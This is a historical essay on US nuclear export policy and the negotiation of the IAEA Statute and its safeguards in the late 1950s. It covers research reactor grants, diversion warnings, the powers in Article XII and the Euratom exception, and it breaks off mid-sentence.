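The Commission also cut its price for uranium enriched to 20% from $25 per gram of uranium-235 in August 1955 to about $16 in November 1956. At the lower price, 6 kg of uranium-235 cost about $96,000. The Commission offered to buy plutonium made from American fuel at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

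From 1956 the United States gave friendly countries up to $350,000 each towards a research reactor and paid the money when the reactor was finished. A grant covered nearly half the cost of South Vietnam's small reactor but less than 4% of Belgium's $10 million project. Lay's 1959 report lists 19 grants awarded by June of that year. By then 17 American-built research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were under construction. The programme closed in June 1960 with 22 grants committed, the last of them to Turkey, Pakistan and Yugoslavia. Officials already expected some countries to have trouble making full use of their reactors.

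Training began before the first reactor exports. In January 1955 the Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* set out plans for a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The first course would start in March, last about seven months, and take up to twenty foreign students at a fee of about $500. By mid-1958 the school had enrolled 328 foreigners in seven courses. The Commission was also ready to give other countries technical libraries, each with about 10,000 of its research reports, and asked for their unclassified papers in return.

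The Board, which coordinated the government's foreign programmes, was equally interested in publicity. It advised officials to release news about peaceful uses of atomic energy just before and after expected news of weapons tests, and drew up a 1955 calendar that listed both side by side.

The largest release of information came at the United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, which opened in Geneva on 8 August 1955. The United States had proposed the meeting and supplied it with many newly declassified papers. In March, Strauss had told the National Security Council that the Commission would build a working reactor there for $300,000 to $400,000 and hoped to leave it in place afterwards. Scientists at Geneva also described how to separate plutonium from used fuel. In 1957 the two agencies called the conference the programme's greatest concrete accomplishment so far.

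A second release followed in December 1956, when the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to declassify everything essential to designing, building and running civilian power reactors. Cooperation became easier because partners no longer had to negotiate how to protect secrets, but the US government also had less to withhold. American companies could now sell most reactor technology and services under a general permit, and the main thing the government still controlled was the supply of enriched uranium and other fissile material.

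### The warnings of Isidor Rabi and Gerard Smith

Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the Commission's General Advisory Committee, warned in 1955 that reactors were going abroad before anyone had worked out the controls. Gerard Smith, Dulles's special assistant for atomic energy, gave the same warning that year.

In 1955 Rabi chaired an expert meeting in Geneva, with Soviet participants, on the diversion of nuclear material. Afterwards he and a colleague named Davis sent the Commission a list of work to be done, which the *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* summarises. They wanted the Commission to find out how much diverted material would be dangerous, which the United States did not yet know even though it had already promised fuel to well over a dozen countries. They also wanted it to test radioactive tracers for following material through a plant, and wanted an engineering firm to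 study how to design a reactor and a chemical plant that would be easy to control.

Smith wrote a paper on control that autumn, and Farley (1955) reported colleagues' reactions to him in a note dated 7 October, *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy*. Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, thought the paper excellent and wanted the government to consider it formally. Dulles had raised the subject himself after Bernard Baruch complained to him that the control problem seemed to have dropped out of sight. Farley assured Dulles that officials had it very much in mind as they drafted the IAEA's statute. He added that the Soviets also had an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb and seemed to be aware of it. Dulles asked only that officials keep paying attention to the problem.

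Farley's note also reports a more alarming draft by Harold Knapp, an analyst in a task group the Commission had set up to study controls. Knapp thought the spread of power reactors and plutonium separation was the main danger, much more than the uranium the United States might supply. He estimated that a reasonably advanced industrial country could build a natural-uranium reactor for $10 million to $15 million and make 20 to 25 kg of plutonium a year. It could use published information to build a separation plant for about half a million dollars more. He named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina among the countries for which a weapons capability was "not remote".

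Knapp probably priced the separation plant much too low. Twelve European countries later budgeted $12 million for a pilot plant at Mol, in Belgium. But his main argument did not depend on the price. A limit of 6 kg on American uranium could not stop a country that used published designs and its own uranium.

The government responded by studying controls while it continued to sign agreements that included inspection rights but left the practical details for later. In April 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission admitted that they had carried out no inspections under the agreements, because they had not yet shipped sizeable quantities of enriched material to any one country. They also admitted that the practical problems of inspection were unsolved. The delay did little harm for small research reactors, but the task group had been asked about power reactors, and by early 1957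 the United States had negotiated eight agreements covering them and was discussing sixteen more.

### How officials judged their own lead and controls

The progress reports are useful because officials wrote them for the National Security Council and not for publication, though those officials were assessing their own work. In 1957 the officials cited a trade publication's poll in eleven countries, in which 75% of those questioned put the United States first in peaceful uses of atomic energy. The result was much closer on nuclear power, where 52% chose the United States, 40% Britain and 8% the Soviet Union.

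Thomas Murray, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, dissented from the 1957 report. He thought private industry was moving too slowly to maintain American leadership, and wanted the government to build several large reactors itself. He predicted that Shippingport would be the only large American source of nuclear electricity by 1960. He was nearly right, as a second large station, Dresden, near Chicago, did not start operating until that year. Lay's 1959 report acknowledged that Britain led the world in building nuclear power stations at home and would have about 300 megawatts installed by the end of 1959, five times Shippingport's output.

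Officials were more confident about exports. American firms dominated sales of research reactors throughout the period, and in 1958 and 1959 they won two orders for large power reactors in Italy, one of them against British, French and Canadian bids. Demand then fell because Western Europe had too much coal and the prospect of new oil and gas fields. Neither the United States nor Britain sold a large power reactor between July 1959 and October 1960. In 1958 the Commission had hoped to make nuclear power competitive in friendly countries within five years, but by 1960 it no longer expected to do so.

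By mid-1958 Commission teams had visited only six American-built reactors abroad, all during startup, and had met no difficulties. Officials still described finding and training enough inspectors for a worldwide system as a formidable problem, and they were studying tamper-proof instruments that might reduce the number needed. In 1959 they adopted what they called an evolutionary approach. They would first write rules for simple reactors, which needed only periodic visits and audits, and deal later with reprocessing plants, where inspectors might have to be permanently on site. By October 1960 American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries, and to more than 20,000 kg of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water. Lay reported that year that inspections were proceeding "without incident".

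That record shows that governments would let foreign inspectors in, which had been in doubt since 1946. It is weaker evidence that the inspectors could have detected cheating, because most of the reactors were small and the general procedures covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat.

### British, Canadian and Soviet offers

| Supplier | Offers abroad by 1960 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
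| Britain | Power stations of 200 megawatts for Italy and 150 for Japan, with fuel; enriched fuel for an Indian research reactor | Draft agreements with West Germany and Japan had safeguards comparable to the American ones |
| Canada | Natural uranium; help in building a large research reactor in India | Safeguards in uranium contracts; from India, a promise of peaceful use |
| Soviet Union | Research reactors for five East European allies, China, Yugoslavia and Egypt; offers of help to many others | No formal inspection |

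Britain and Canada competed with the United States in nuclear trade but mostly supported it on safeguards. The United States offered credit and guarantees to buyers in the Euratom countries and deferred payment for fuel elsewhere. The British argued that these subsidies put their firms at an unfair disadvantage, and they warned against a subsidy race. Britain also sold the results of its publicly funded research, while the United States gave its own away.

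The Soviet Union announced its own aid programme in 1955. Outside its bloc it mostly offered isotopes and training, and American officials said in 1957 that this was not a significant challenge. When the Americans asked whether Moscow would apply the same safeguards, they got an evasive answer. The Soviets later claimed that they supplied material to their allies with "no strings attached". But the *Report for Atomic Energy Commission* records an American impression from the 1955 talks that Moscow planned to supply its allies with fuel and keep control of reprocessing. If so, the allies would never have held separated plutonium, and the Soviets would have had less need for inspectors.

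India was best placed to play suppliers off against one another. It does not appear on the American lists of agreements, and in 1957 officials thought it was determined to avoid safeguards. It had its own uranium, Canada was helping it with a research reactor, and Britain provided fuel for a smaller one. The United States supplied heavy water for the Canadian-designed reactor and asked only for a promise of peaceful use, not for a right to inspect. Whether this help led to India's 1974 nuclear test became a central dispute two decades later. In 1960, when India invited bids for a 300-megawatt power station, officials heard that the Soviet Union would offer a large reactor on easy credit and without safeguards.

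### Where competition weakened the American terms

Competition mostly affected the financial terms of American offers. The United States cut fuel prices, deferred payments and guaranteed some costs, but it did not give up inspection of enriched fuel to win a sale from a rival. When it agreed to supply 90% enriched fuel, the new rules required stricter controls in return. The largest exception to American inspection was Euratom, which Washington allowed to inspect its own members' plants for reasons that had more to do with European unity than with competing suppliers.

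Natural uranium had been scarce in 1953, but by 1959 the world had a surplus. In May 1958 the Commission let American producers sell uranium privately abroad, partly so that they could compete. They could sell one country no more than 1,000 kg in total without safeguards. This exemption was cautious, since the limit was a tenth of the roughly 10 tonnes that the IAEA later set as a significant quantity. But a buyer who wanted more uranium without safeguards could look to other suppliers.

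The Western uranium producers were therefore willing to require safeguards only if all the others did the same. France supported IAEA safeguards but would not commit to applying them to its own sales. In 1959 officials wrote that the uranium surplus was making a common position increasingly difficult to maintain. Some customers also wanted reactors that did not need enriched fuel, and the Commission began to spend more on heavy-water designs that could burn natural uranium, including up to $5 million over five years on research to support Canada's programme.

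By October 1960 the two agencies wanted the other suppliers to apply comparable safeguards to their own sales. They told the Council that the United States would have to reassess its safeguards policy if that effort failed.

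## 1954 to 1957: negotiating the IAEA's founding statute

While signing agreements with individual countries, American officials were also negotiating the international agency that Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. The talks began in January 1954 as an exchange of notes between Washington and Moscow, grew into a drafting group of eight states and then twelve, and ended in October 1956 with a conference of more than eighty states in New York. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, compare the successive drafts in *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency*. The inspectors' powers grew a great deal from draft to draft, but they applied only to countries that asked for the agency's help or volunteered for inspection.

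### Moscow's condition and the American threat to go ahead

In January 1954 Dulles proposed private talks on the agency to the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account from 1956, Moscow replied that it wanted the meetings to alternate between the agency and a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. Later that month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, produced a draft pledge for five powers, including communist China, never to use such weapons. The Americans refused. They saw nuclear weapons as their side's strongest defence and argued that a paper promise might tempt an aggressor to attack in the hope that the victim would hesitate.

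On 19 March Dulles gave the Soviets an outline of the agency. Molotov's reply in April mostly ignored it but raised two technical objections: the small amounts of nuclear material that governments were likely to deposit would not reduce their weapons programmes, and power reactors would produce new weapons material as a by-product. He was right about the reactors. Dulles had not understood the point, and Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts that Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the material from spreading, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

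On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. It brought in Britain and Canada, then France and the uranium producers Belgium and South Africa, and finally Australia and Portugal. The eight states planned to agree on a text, set up the agency and then invite other countries to join. The threat to proceed without Moscow was credible because the group included every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc and the main supplier of enriched fuel.

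Going ahead without the Soviet Union would have changed the agency's purpose, because Eisenhower had wanted a pool that would reduce both countries' stockpiles. If the Soviets deposited nothing, the United States had little reason to lock up its own material. In November 1954 Lodge told the UN that the agency might instead be a clearing house, which would match requests with suppliers and hold no material itself.

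That same month Moscow dropped its demand that a weapons pledge come first. In December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the agency, and on 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and promised 50 kilograms of fissile material. The threat probably helped, since a Soviet boycott would have left the Americans with all the credit. By then the eight states had a nearly finished draft, and developing countries had responded enthusiastically to the promise of nuclear energy, as Roehrlich notes. The change of leadership in Moscow also mattered. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

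### Experts in Geneva, August 1955

The United States had also suggested that experts study how a government might divert material from a power reactor. The experts met in Geneva from 22 to 27 August 1955, just after the UN scientific conference there. The delegates came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France and Czechoslovakia.

Rabi, who led the American side, promised to keep the discussion technical. His team proposed marking reactor fuel with radioactive tracers, which Rabi later urged the Atomic Energy Commission to test. According to Roehrlich, the Americans had drafted this half-finished idea at short notice in a Geneva hotel room. They complained that the Soviets had come unprepared. The experts did not agree on a method, but scientists from both blocs had discussed auditing and inspection together for the first time.

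Rabi also compared safeguards to the terms of a contract, a principle that outlasted the tracers. A country that asked the agency for a kilogram of enriched uranium would accept thorough supervision of that uranium, but the agency would have no right to supervise the rest of its nuclear work. The American bilateral agreements already worked this way, and the principle made inspection much easier to accept.

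Rabi reported to Dulles that the Soviets showed no enthusiasm for inspection but seemed willing to admit that it might work. In September, Smith recorded Rabi's belief that even a country like India would start making nuclear weapons once it had some plutonium.

Other American officials doubted that anyone could make safeguards effective, and some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were enormous. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, considered whether the United States should withdraw its offer to spread peaceful nuclear technology. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who worried less about diversion. His argument about other suppliers was stronger for natural-uranium reactors, which Britain and Canada could already supply, than for enriched fuel.

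### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

As late as July 1955 the Soviet government wanted an agency that gave advice, put suppliers in touch with buyers, and left each buyer to guard its own material. On 1 October it sent a note accepting that the agency could hold fissile material itself and should have inspectors to visit the plants of countries it helped, with due regard for their sovereignty.

The note also contained several demands:

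- The agency should report to the UN Security Council as well as the General Assembly.
- Any state should be able to join, which would have let in communist China.
- The five permanent members of the Security Council should have permanent seats on the agency's Board, and India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania should sit on the first one.
- Financial decisions should need a three-quarters majority.
- The International Court of Justice should hear disputes only if both sides agreed.

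The State Department thought the Geneva talks might have changed Soviet minds, but the only evidence is that the note followed them by just five weeks. Moscow also had a simpler reason to agree, since the inspectors would never visit the Soviet Union. It had refused in 1946 when the Americans asked it to open its own mines and factories, but in 1955 they asked it only to approve the inspection of other countries.

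The two governments also had a common interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. Bechhoefer and Stein suggest that U.S. and Soviet interests "might coincide" here, and State Department officials had noticed the same thing that autumn. This helps to explain why Moscow did not block the inspectors, though it does less to explain why Moscow still asked only for a promise of peaceful use on its own exports.

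In its note, the Soviet Union proposed a meeting to revise the draft. To keep Moscow from taking the initiative, Washington sent its own invitations later in October to the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The drafting group now had twelve members.

### How the inspection powers grew

The American outline of March 1954 mentioned safeguards against diversion. The texts that followed put less weight on them, partly because an agency acting as a clearing house would handle little material. Britain produced a draft in December 1954 and worked it into a joint text with the United States and Canada early the next year. The joint text allowed, in broad terms, some inspection of the help the agency gave, but did not list inspection among the agency's functions. The eight states revised this text and circulated it to 84 governments on 22 August 1955, the day the Geneva experts first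 met.

That winter, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the draft together. They agreed that it had to define the agency's controls more clearly and expand them, and they wrote a full system of safeguards for it, which they considered the minimum that would allow the United States to supply the agency with fissile material. India, which would become the chief critic of safeguards, had meanwhile asked for more time to prepare, so the twelve states postponed their meeting to late February. The American officials used the delay to strengthen their text.

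The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956, in State Department offices, without journalists or a published record. They accepted a much longer safeguards article and added an option for the agency to apply safeguards to a bilateral agreement if both parties asked. At the end Zarubin suggested that they vote on the Statute as a whole instead of article by article. Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union had reservations about particular provisions, but every delegation voted for the complete text.

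In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) wrote that the most significant feature of the talks was their success. He gave much of the credit to procedure, which he thought deserved unusual attention in any dealings with the Soviet Union. Private meetings removed the audience for propaganda, and Zarubin's single vote let a government object to an article without having to defeat it.

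### What Article XII lets the agency do

The British Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) reproduces the text that the New York conference adopted. Article III lists the agency's functions. It may assist research, arrange supplies of material and equipment, spread information, train scientists, set safety standards and, now explicitly, run safeguards. Article XII sets out seven powers, which the agency has over its own projects and wherever the parties to another arrangement ask for them:

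1. It can examine the design of reactors and other special equipment. It may withhold approval only if the design would serve a military purpose, break the safety rules or get in the way of safeguards.
2. It can require the health and safety measures it prescribes.
3. It can require operating records that account for natural uranium and thorium as well as fissile material.
4. It can call for progress reports.
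5. It can approve or reject the method of reprocessing used fuel, and it has a say in what happens to the plutonium that comes out.
6. It can send inspectors, after consulting the government about who they are. They have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material, and to the people who work with it.
7. If a government does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, it can stop its help and take back material and equipment.

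Together, the design, the records and the visits let inspectors check how much plutonium a reactor should have made.

Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, the head of the agency's staff, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the government to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can then cut off help and demand the return of what the agency supplied. Bechhoefer and Stein point out that the return of misused material would depend on the cooperation of the government that had misused it. The Security Council could do more, but only if none of its permanent members used a veto. Soviet negotiators had asked for the link to the Council, and Fischer observes that this link gave Moscow the veto that the Baruch Plan had tried to rule out.

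The inspection powers were new for an international body, and Bechhoefer and Stein called them "truly unprecedented", but American inspectors already had substantially the same rights of access under the bilateral agreements. That similarity is good evidence that the United States shaped this part of the Statute more than anyone else. The delegates in New York made only small changes to the inspectors' rights. For example, they voted 77 to none for a Swiss proposal to let local officials accompany inspectors, provided the officials did not delay them.

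The delegates could not agree on what a "military purpose" was. France wanted to limit the phrase to nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would in theory have allowed the agency to help with a submarine engine. India wanted the agency to refuse all help to countries with military programmes, because fuel from the agency would free their own material for bombs. The conference did not define the phrase and left the problem to the Board.

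Nothing in the Statute helped the agency find secret plants. In 1948, the UN's experts had identified the inability to find such plants as a central weakness of the Soviet inspection plan.

### Seats on the Board of Governors

Before the New York conference, the hardest question was who would sit on the Board, because the Board does most of the governing. It approves projects and safeguards agreements, and it decides whether a country has broken its undertakings. Every member has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget.

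The eight states first considered giving more votes to countries that contributed more, as the World Bank does. Experts advised that contributions such as ore, enriched uranium and engineers were too different to compare. The idea was also a political problem, because the United States would have had nearly 99% of the votes if they had been based on the fissile material that governments later promised.

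The group then considered permanent seats for the United States, Britain, Canada and France. It dropped the idea because other countries would eventually build large programmes, a permanent member might contribute little, and all eight countries in the group wanted a permanent seat.

The August 1955 draft of the statute proposed a Board of sixteen members, only six of them elected by the General Conference. Developing countries objected at the UN that autumn, and the twelve states negotiating the statute enlarged the Board to 23.

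| How a country gets a seat | Seats |
|---|---|
| Being one of the five members most advanced in nuclear technology | 5 |
| Being the most advanced member in a region that those five do not cover | 5 |
| Producing uranium (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal take turns) | 2 |
| Supplying technical assistance | 1 |
| Election by the General Conference | 10 |

The outgoing Board fills the first thirteen seats. In 1956 the five most advanced members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. They came from three of the Statute's eight regions, which left five seats for the other regions. The five could expect to keep their seats for as long as they remained the most advanced, whether or not they contributed anything to the agency. Denmark and Iran proposed that the Board take contributions into account, but withdrew the proposal. Each Board member has one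 vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority.

At the conference, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to add seats for Africa and the Middle East. It failed on a vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions. The twelve drafting states, including the Soviet Union and India, had all urged delegates to leave the formula for allocating seats unchanged, and without their joint support the formula might well have been defeated. In return, they agreed that the General Conference would consider a review of the Statute at its fifth annual session. The formula's critics also got all six elected places on the commission that prepared the agency's first meetings.

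### India, the Soviet Union and the charge of colonialism

Safeguards took up about half of the debates in New York. India led the opposition. It had wanted the safeguards to be set in each agreement, so that the Board could ask less of some countries than the Statute allowed, but it never put this to a vote. India, Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia proposed that governments account only for the fissile material they had received, and not for natural uranium or the plutonium their reactors made. India also wanted countries to be free to stockpile that plutonium for peaceful use, under inspection.

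The Indian delegation argued that the Board would otherwise control a country's fuel forever, and might hold back that country's economic development for political or commercial reasons. The fear was reasonable because the countries with the most to sell would always be on the Board.

Zarubin attacked the safeguards more broadly, telling the conference that they infringed the sovereignty of the countries receiving help and that a promise of peaceful use and regular reports would be enough. He said inspection would be meaningful only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons, and only if it covered the supplying countries too. According to Roehrlich, the Soviets also backed newly independent states that called safeguards a new form of superpower colonialism.

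The critics were right that the system was unequal. Thailand proposed letting any country volunteer its own nuclear activities for inspection, partly for the sake of equality. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all supported the amendment, but none offered its own plants. Bechhoefer and Stein defend the system by arguing that three countries with atomic weapons are less dangerous than eighty. That is a good reason to inspect newcomers, but it doesn't explain why the three should have been exempt.

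Zarubin's speeches had little effect on the text. His government had proposed inspectors for recipient countries a year earlier, and it voted for the Statute. It could side with the developing countries in public and still get the inspections.

### The compromise on uranium and plutonium

Inspectors cannot work out how much plutonium a reactor should produce unless they know how much natural uranium went into it. France joined India in asking the conference to leave natural uranium out of the accounts, but the Americans refused to give way and it stayed in.

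The twelve-state draft had given the agency almost complete control over the plutonium from its projects, but the final statute loosened that control. A country may keep, under continuing safeguards, as much plutonium as it can use in research or in reactors that exist or are under construction. It must deposit the rest with the agency, which has to return it promptly when the country has a use for it.

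Suppose a country gets a power reactor through the agency. The reactor makes 35 kg of plutonium a year, and the country's laboratories can use 5 kg of it. After five years, the reactor would have made 175 kg.

- Under the twelve-state draft, the agency would have decided what happened to all of it.
- Under India's proposal, the country could have kept all 175 kg in its own store, enough for more than twenty bombs.
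- Under the compromise, the country keeps 25 kg and deposits 150 kg with the agency.

Inspectors could have watched an Indian-style stockpile, but a government that seized it could have turned the plutonium metal into bomb parts in little more than a week. The Americans therefore wanted to prevent the stockpile, not just monitor it. Plutonium had few peaceful uses in 1957, so the compromise would have sent nearly all of it to the agency. The concession would matter more if countries learned to run reactors on plutonium, because they could then ask for their deposits back.

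With this settled, the conference approved the Statute unanimously. Goldschmidt's *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977) gives the date as 23 October 1956 and the number of countries as 81.

### Why members need not accept safeguards

A country that joins the IAEA agrees to pay its share of the budget and, loosely, to provide information it thinks would be helpful. Safeguards, including inspections, begin only when the country signs an agreement for a project or asks for them.

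Roehrlich says that the Soviet and Indian delegations weakened the system by getting inspection limited to the agency's own assistance. Fischer finds this limit already in the eight-state draft, written before either country joined the group. The other evidence favours Fischer. The State Department describes the inspection in the early 1955 text as covering the agency's own assistance, and Rabi was explaining his contract principle that August. India and the Soviet Union probably defended a limit that the Americans had already accepted. Washington had its own reasons to accept it, since requiring all members to accept inspection would have raised the question of inspecting American plants.

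A country with its own uranium and a reactor from a friendly supplier could therefore join the agency, sit on its Board and keep that reactor closed to the agency's inspectors. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, concludes that the negotiators knew their compromises would weaken control and preferred an imperfect system to none.

Suppliers did not have to use the agency's safeguards either. Bechhoefer and Stein warned that the agency's controls could fail completely if the big suppliers offered easier terms on their own. In August 1956 the United States proposed talks on uniform safeguards for all bilateral agreements, no weaker than those in the Statute, and said Britain, Canada and France were interested. The Soviet Union had already answered in July that the subject could wait until governments had ratified the Statute.

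### The American fuel offer and the final balance

Seventy countries signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. That day Strauss read out a message from Eisenhower pledging 5,000 kg of uranium-235. Eisenhower also promised to match whatever all other members contributed before July 1960, but Britain and the Soviet Union together pledged only 70 kg.

The offer came three days after the conference had adopted the text, so it can't have directly won votes there. But in February, five days before the twelve states began drafting, Eisenhower had set aside his reserve of fuel for use abroad, and every delegation could see that the United States would be supplying the fuel. The Statute also made the agency a less attractive source of fuel than the United States, its main backer. Members at first pledged material to the agency for one year at a time, while American bilateral agreements generally promised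 fuel for at least five years.

Eisenhower's hope of shrinking the American and Soviet arsenals was gone. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four tasks the president had in mind for the agency was likely to be carried out soon.

The Statute needed eighteen ratifications to enter into force, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The Americans, British and Canadians could therefore have started the agency without the Soviet Union. The agency came into being on 29 July 1957.

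Delegations seldom recorded why they made concessions, so the causes in the table are inferences from the timing of each concession and what each side stood to lose.

| What Washington sought | What it got | What it conceded | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet membership without a prior ban on using nuclear weapons | Moscow dropped the condition in November 1954 and joined the talks in July 1955 | Reports to the Security Council; no compulsory role for the International Court | Mainly the threat to proceed alone, helped by the change of leadership in Moscow |
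| Inspectors with wide access to agency projects | Nearly all the access it wanted | Local officials may accompany inspectors | American supply, since Washington treated these powers as its minimum for providing fuel |
| Accounts for natural uranium, and agency control of plutonium | Natural uranium stayed in the accounts; surplus plutonium goes to the agency | Countries keep the plutonium they can use and can reclaim the rest | Negotiating procedure: a compromise in New York that cleared the way for a unanimous vote |
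| A Board on which the main suppliers were secure | Lasting seats for the five most advanced countries | Ten elected seats out of 23, and no weighted votes | Supply justified the seats; procedure protected them, because the twelve drafting states stood together |
| A pool that reduced the Soviet stockpile | A Soviet promise of 50 kg | A promise of 5,000 kg | Nothing worked; American supply could fill the pool but could not make Moscow contribute |
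| The same safeguards on every supplier's exports | An option to invite the agency in | Soviet exports continued without inspection | Nothing worked; Moscow had its own reactors and fuel to offer |

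## 1957 to 1965: from American inspectors to IAEA inspectors

The IAEA began work in Vienna in October 1957. Article XII of its Statute gave it wide inspection powers, but only where the agency supplied something or a government invited it in. At first it had nothing to inspect, and it went on to supply almost nothing. It became an inspectorate because the United States handed over inspections that American officials had been doing, and because the Soviet Union stopped opposing it.

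### An agency with little to inspect

The agency's staff asked every producing member what material it would provide. The United States added 70 kg to its pledge of 5,000 kg of uranium-235, to match the British and Soviet offers. Canada, India, Ceylon, South Africa, Norway and Portugal made smaller offers, mostly of natural uranium or thorium. Fischer reports that hardly any of this material ever reached Vienna. The agency did not build a store or hire guards.

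Buyers had no reason to go through the IAEA, since dealing directly with the United States was simpler and quicker and cost no more. American law kept the IAEA from offering a better price. Lay reported in 1958 that the Atomic Energy Commission could supply the IAEA only on terms comparable to those for domestic users. Commissioner Harold Vance opposed special terms because, according to Ozga, he thought the IAEA would then compete with the United States for supply contracts.

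Officials in Washington also preferred bilateral agreements because they could choose their partners, whereas the agency would have had to serve any member, whatever its politics or alliances. Another reason was that the agency had no working safeguards, but this reasoning was circular, because the agency could hardly develop safeguards while every country bought elsewhere.

The Board of Governors was slow to help. It met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958, and took 25 meetings to decide whether to recruit any safeguards staff. India proposed doing without a safeguards division for the time being, and Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies supported the proposal. The Board rejected it by 17 votes to 6 on 27 June 1958. The next month Sterling Cole, the agency's first Director General, appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's director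 and only member.

Smith had nothing to do until Japan asked the agency for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. Canada in effect donated it. Both governments wanted to break the deadlock in the Board. The amount was less than a third of what the IAEA later counted as enough for one bomb. The staff proposed that Japan submit its reactor drawings, send in reports and admit inspectors, with further details to follow. According to Ozga, the governors rejected this first draft as excessive and open-ended. France, India and the United Arab Republic (a union of Egypt and Syria) thought natural uranium needed no safeguards. In January 1959 the Board approved rules for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

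### The Euratom exception

Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union where governments were planning nuclear power on a large scale, so international inspectors would have had the most work there. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) came into being on 1 January 1958. Its members were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

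Euratom and the United States signed a cooperation agreement on 8 November 1958. They planned to have American-type reactors with a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts of electricity running in Euratom's six member countries by the end of 1963. According to Lay, the United States offered to lend up to $135 million of an estimated capital cost of $350 million. It would also guarantee a maximum cost for making the fuel elements and a minimum life for them, and sell Euratom 30,000 kg of uranium-235 over twenty years. That amount of uranium was six times the American pledge to the IAEA and one and a half times the reserve Eisenhower had set aside for foreign use in 1956.

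Euratom's own inspectors would check that none of this material went into weapons. The United States would help set up the inspection system, approve its principles and consult Euratom often about how it was working. It could end the programme if Euratom departed from those principles. The two sides also exchanged letters allowing each to verify the other's system by "mutually approved scientific methods". But American officials would not routinely inspect European plants, although they could inspect plants in Turkey or Japan that way.

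The State Department and Eisenhower wanted to strengthen Western European institutions. They hoped that shared nuclear industries would tie a democratic West Germany to its neighbours, help end the enmity between Germany and France, and make a region short of coal less dependent on imported oil. Ozga adds a commercial motive, since the programme would open a market for American reactors.

Cole fought the agreement. He had chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and understood the harm it would do to his agency. In May 1958 he sent angry telegrams to Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the IAEA's Board, told the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". At a meeting in Washington on 6 June, Strauss sided with Cole, arguing that if Euratom could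 inspect itself, other regions might form atomic organisations to keep international inspectors out.

The doubts went beyond safeguards. France was in a political crisis that spring, and Dulles told Strauss in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) that Washington could proceed only by assuming the French would honour the treaties that created Euratom.

Cole won three concessions. The agency would have first option to buy any plutonium Euratom did not need. Euratom would consult the agency to make their two systems "reasonably compatible". And if the agency set up an international system, Euratom and the United States would discuss letting it take over. None of these concessions sent agency inspectors into European plants. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission told the National Security Council that agency inspection of the programme was politically infeasible for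 the time being.

Fischer also attributes the American choice to the fact that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system while the IAEA had none. Lay's account makes this doubtful, because Euratom was six months old and the United States was still promising to help it establish its system. Both inspectorates were untested, and Washington chose between them on political grounds.

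The Euratom agreement suggests that the American lead did not produce the safeguards rules by itself. Six European governments wanted reactors whose fuel they could buy in quantity only from the United States. Washington could have made the sale conditional on IAEA inspection. The Europeans might have refused, but American officials did not make the demand, because they cared more about European unity.

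IAEA inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe for almost twenty years, until an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom let them in. The Soviet Union lost any prospect of international oversight of West Germany, the country it distrusted most, so it had one less reason to help build the IAEA's safeguards. Ozga reports that non-European states thought the supporters of safeguards were hypocritical, and that South Africa linked its refusal of stricter controls to the concessions the Europeans had received.

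### The search for a common front among Western suppliers

A buyer who disliked American terms could look for another seller, so from 1957 American officials met their counterparts from Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa to work out uniform conditions. France, Belgium and Portugal joined the group from 1959.

The five original members all said they favoured controls on uranium, but none wanted to lose sales over them. Canada would not insist on safeguards unless every other seller did. Australia and South Africa avoided formal commitments. Ozga found that South Africa voluntarily reported its uranium exports to the group for a while, but stopped when the others did not do the same.

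They also disagreed about how much material was too little to bother with. Britain proposed exemption limits of 100 grams for fissile material, 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 20 tonnes for thorium and depleted uranium, as Ozga reports. The Americans thought these too generous, and the earlier rule for natural-uranium reactors bears them out. If an operator removes the fuel after drawing 1,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne:

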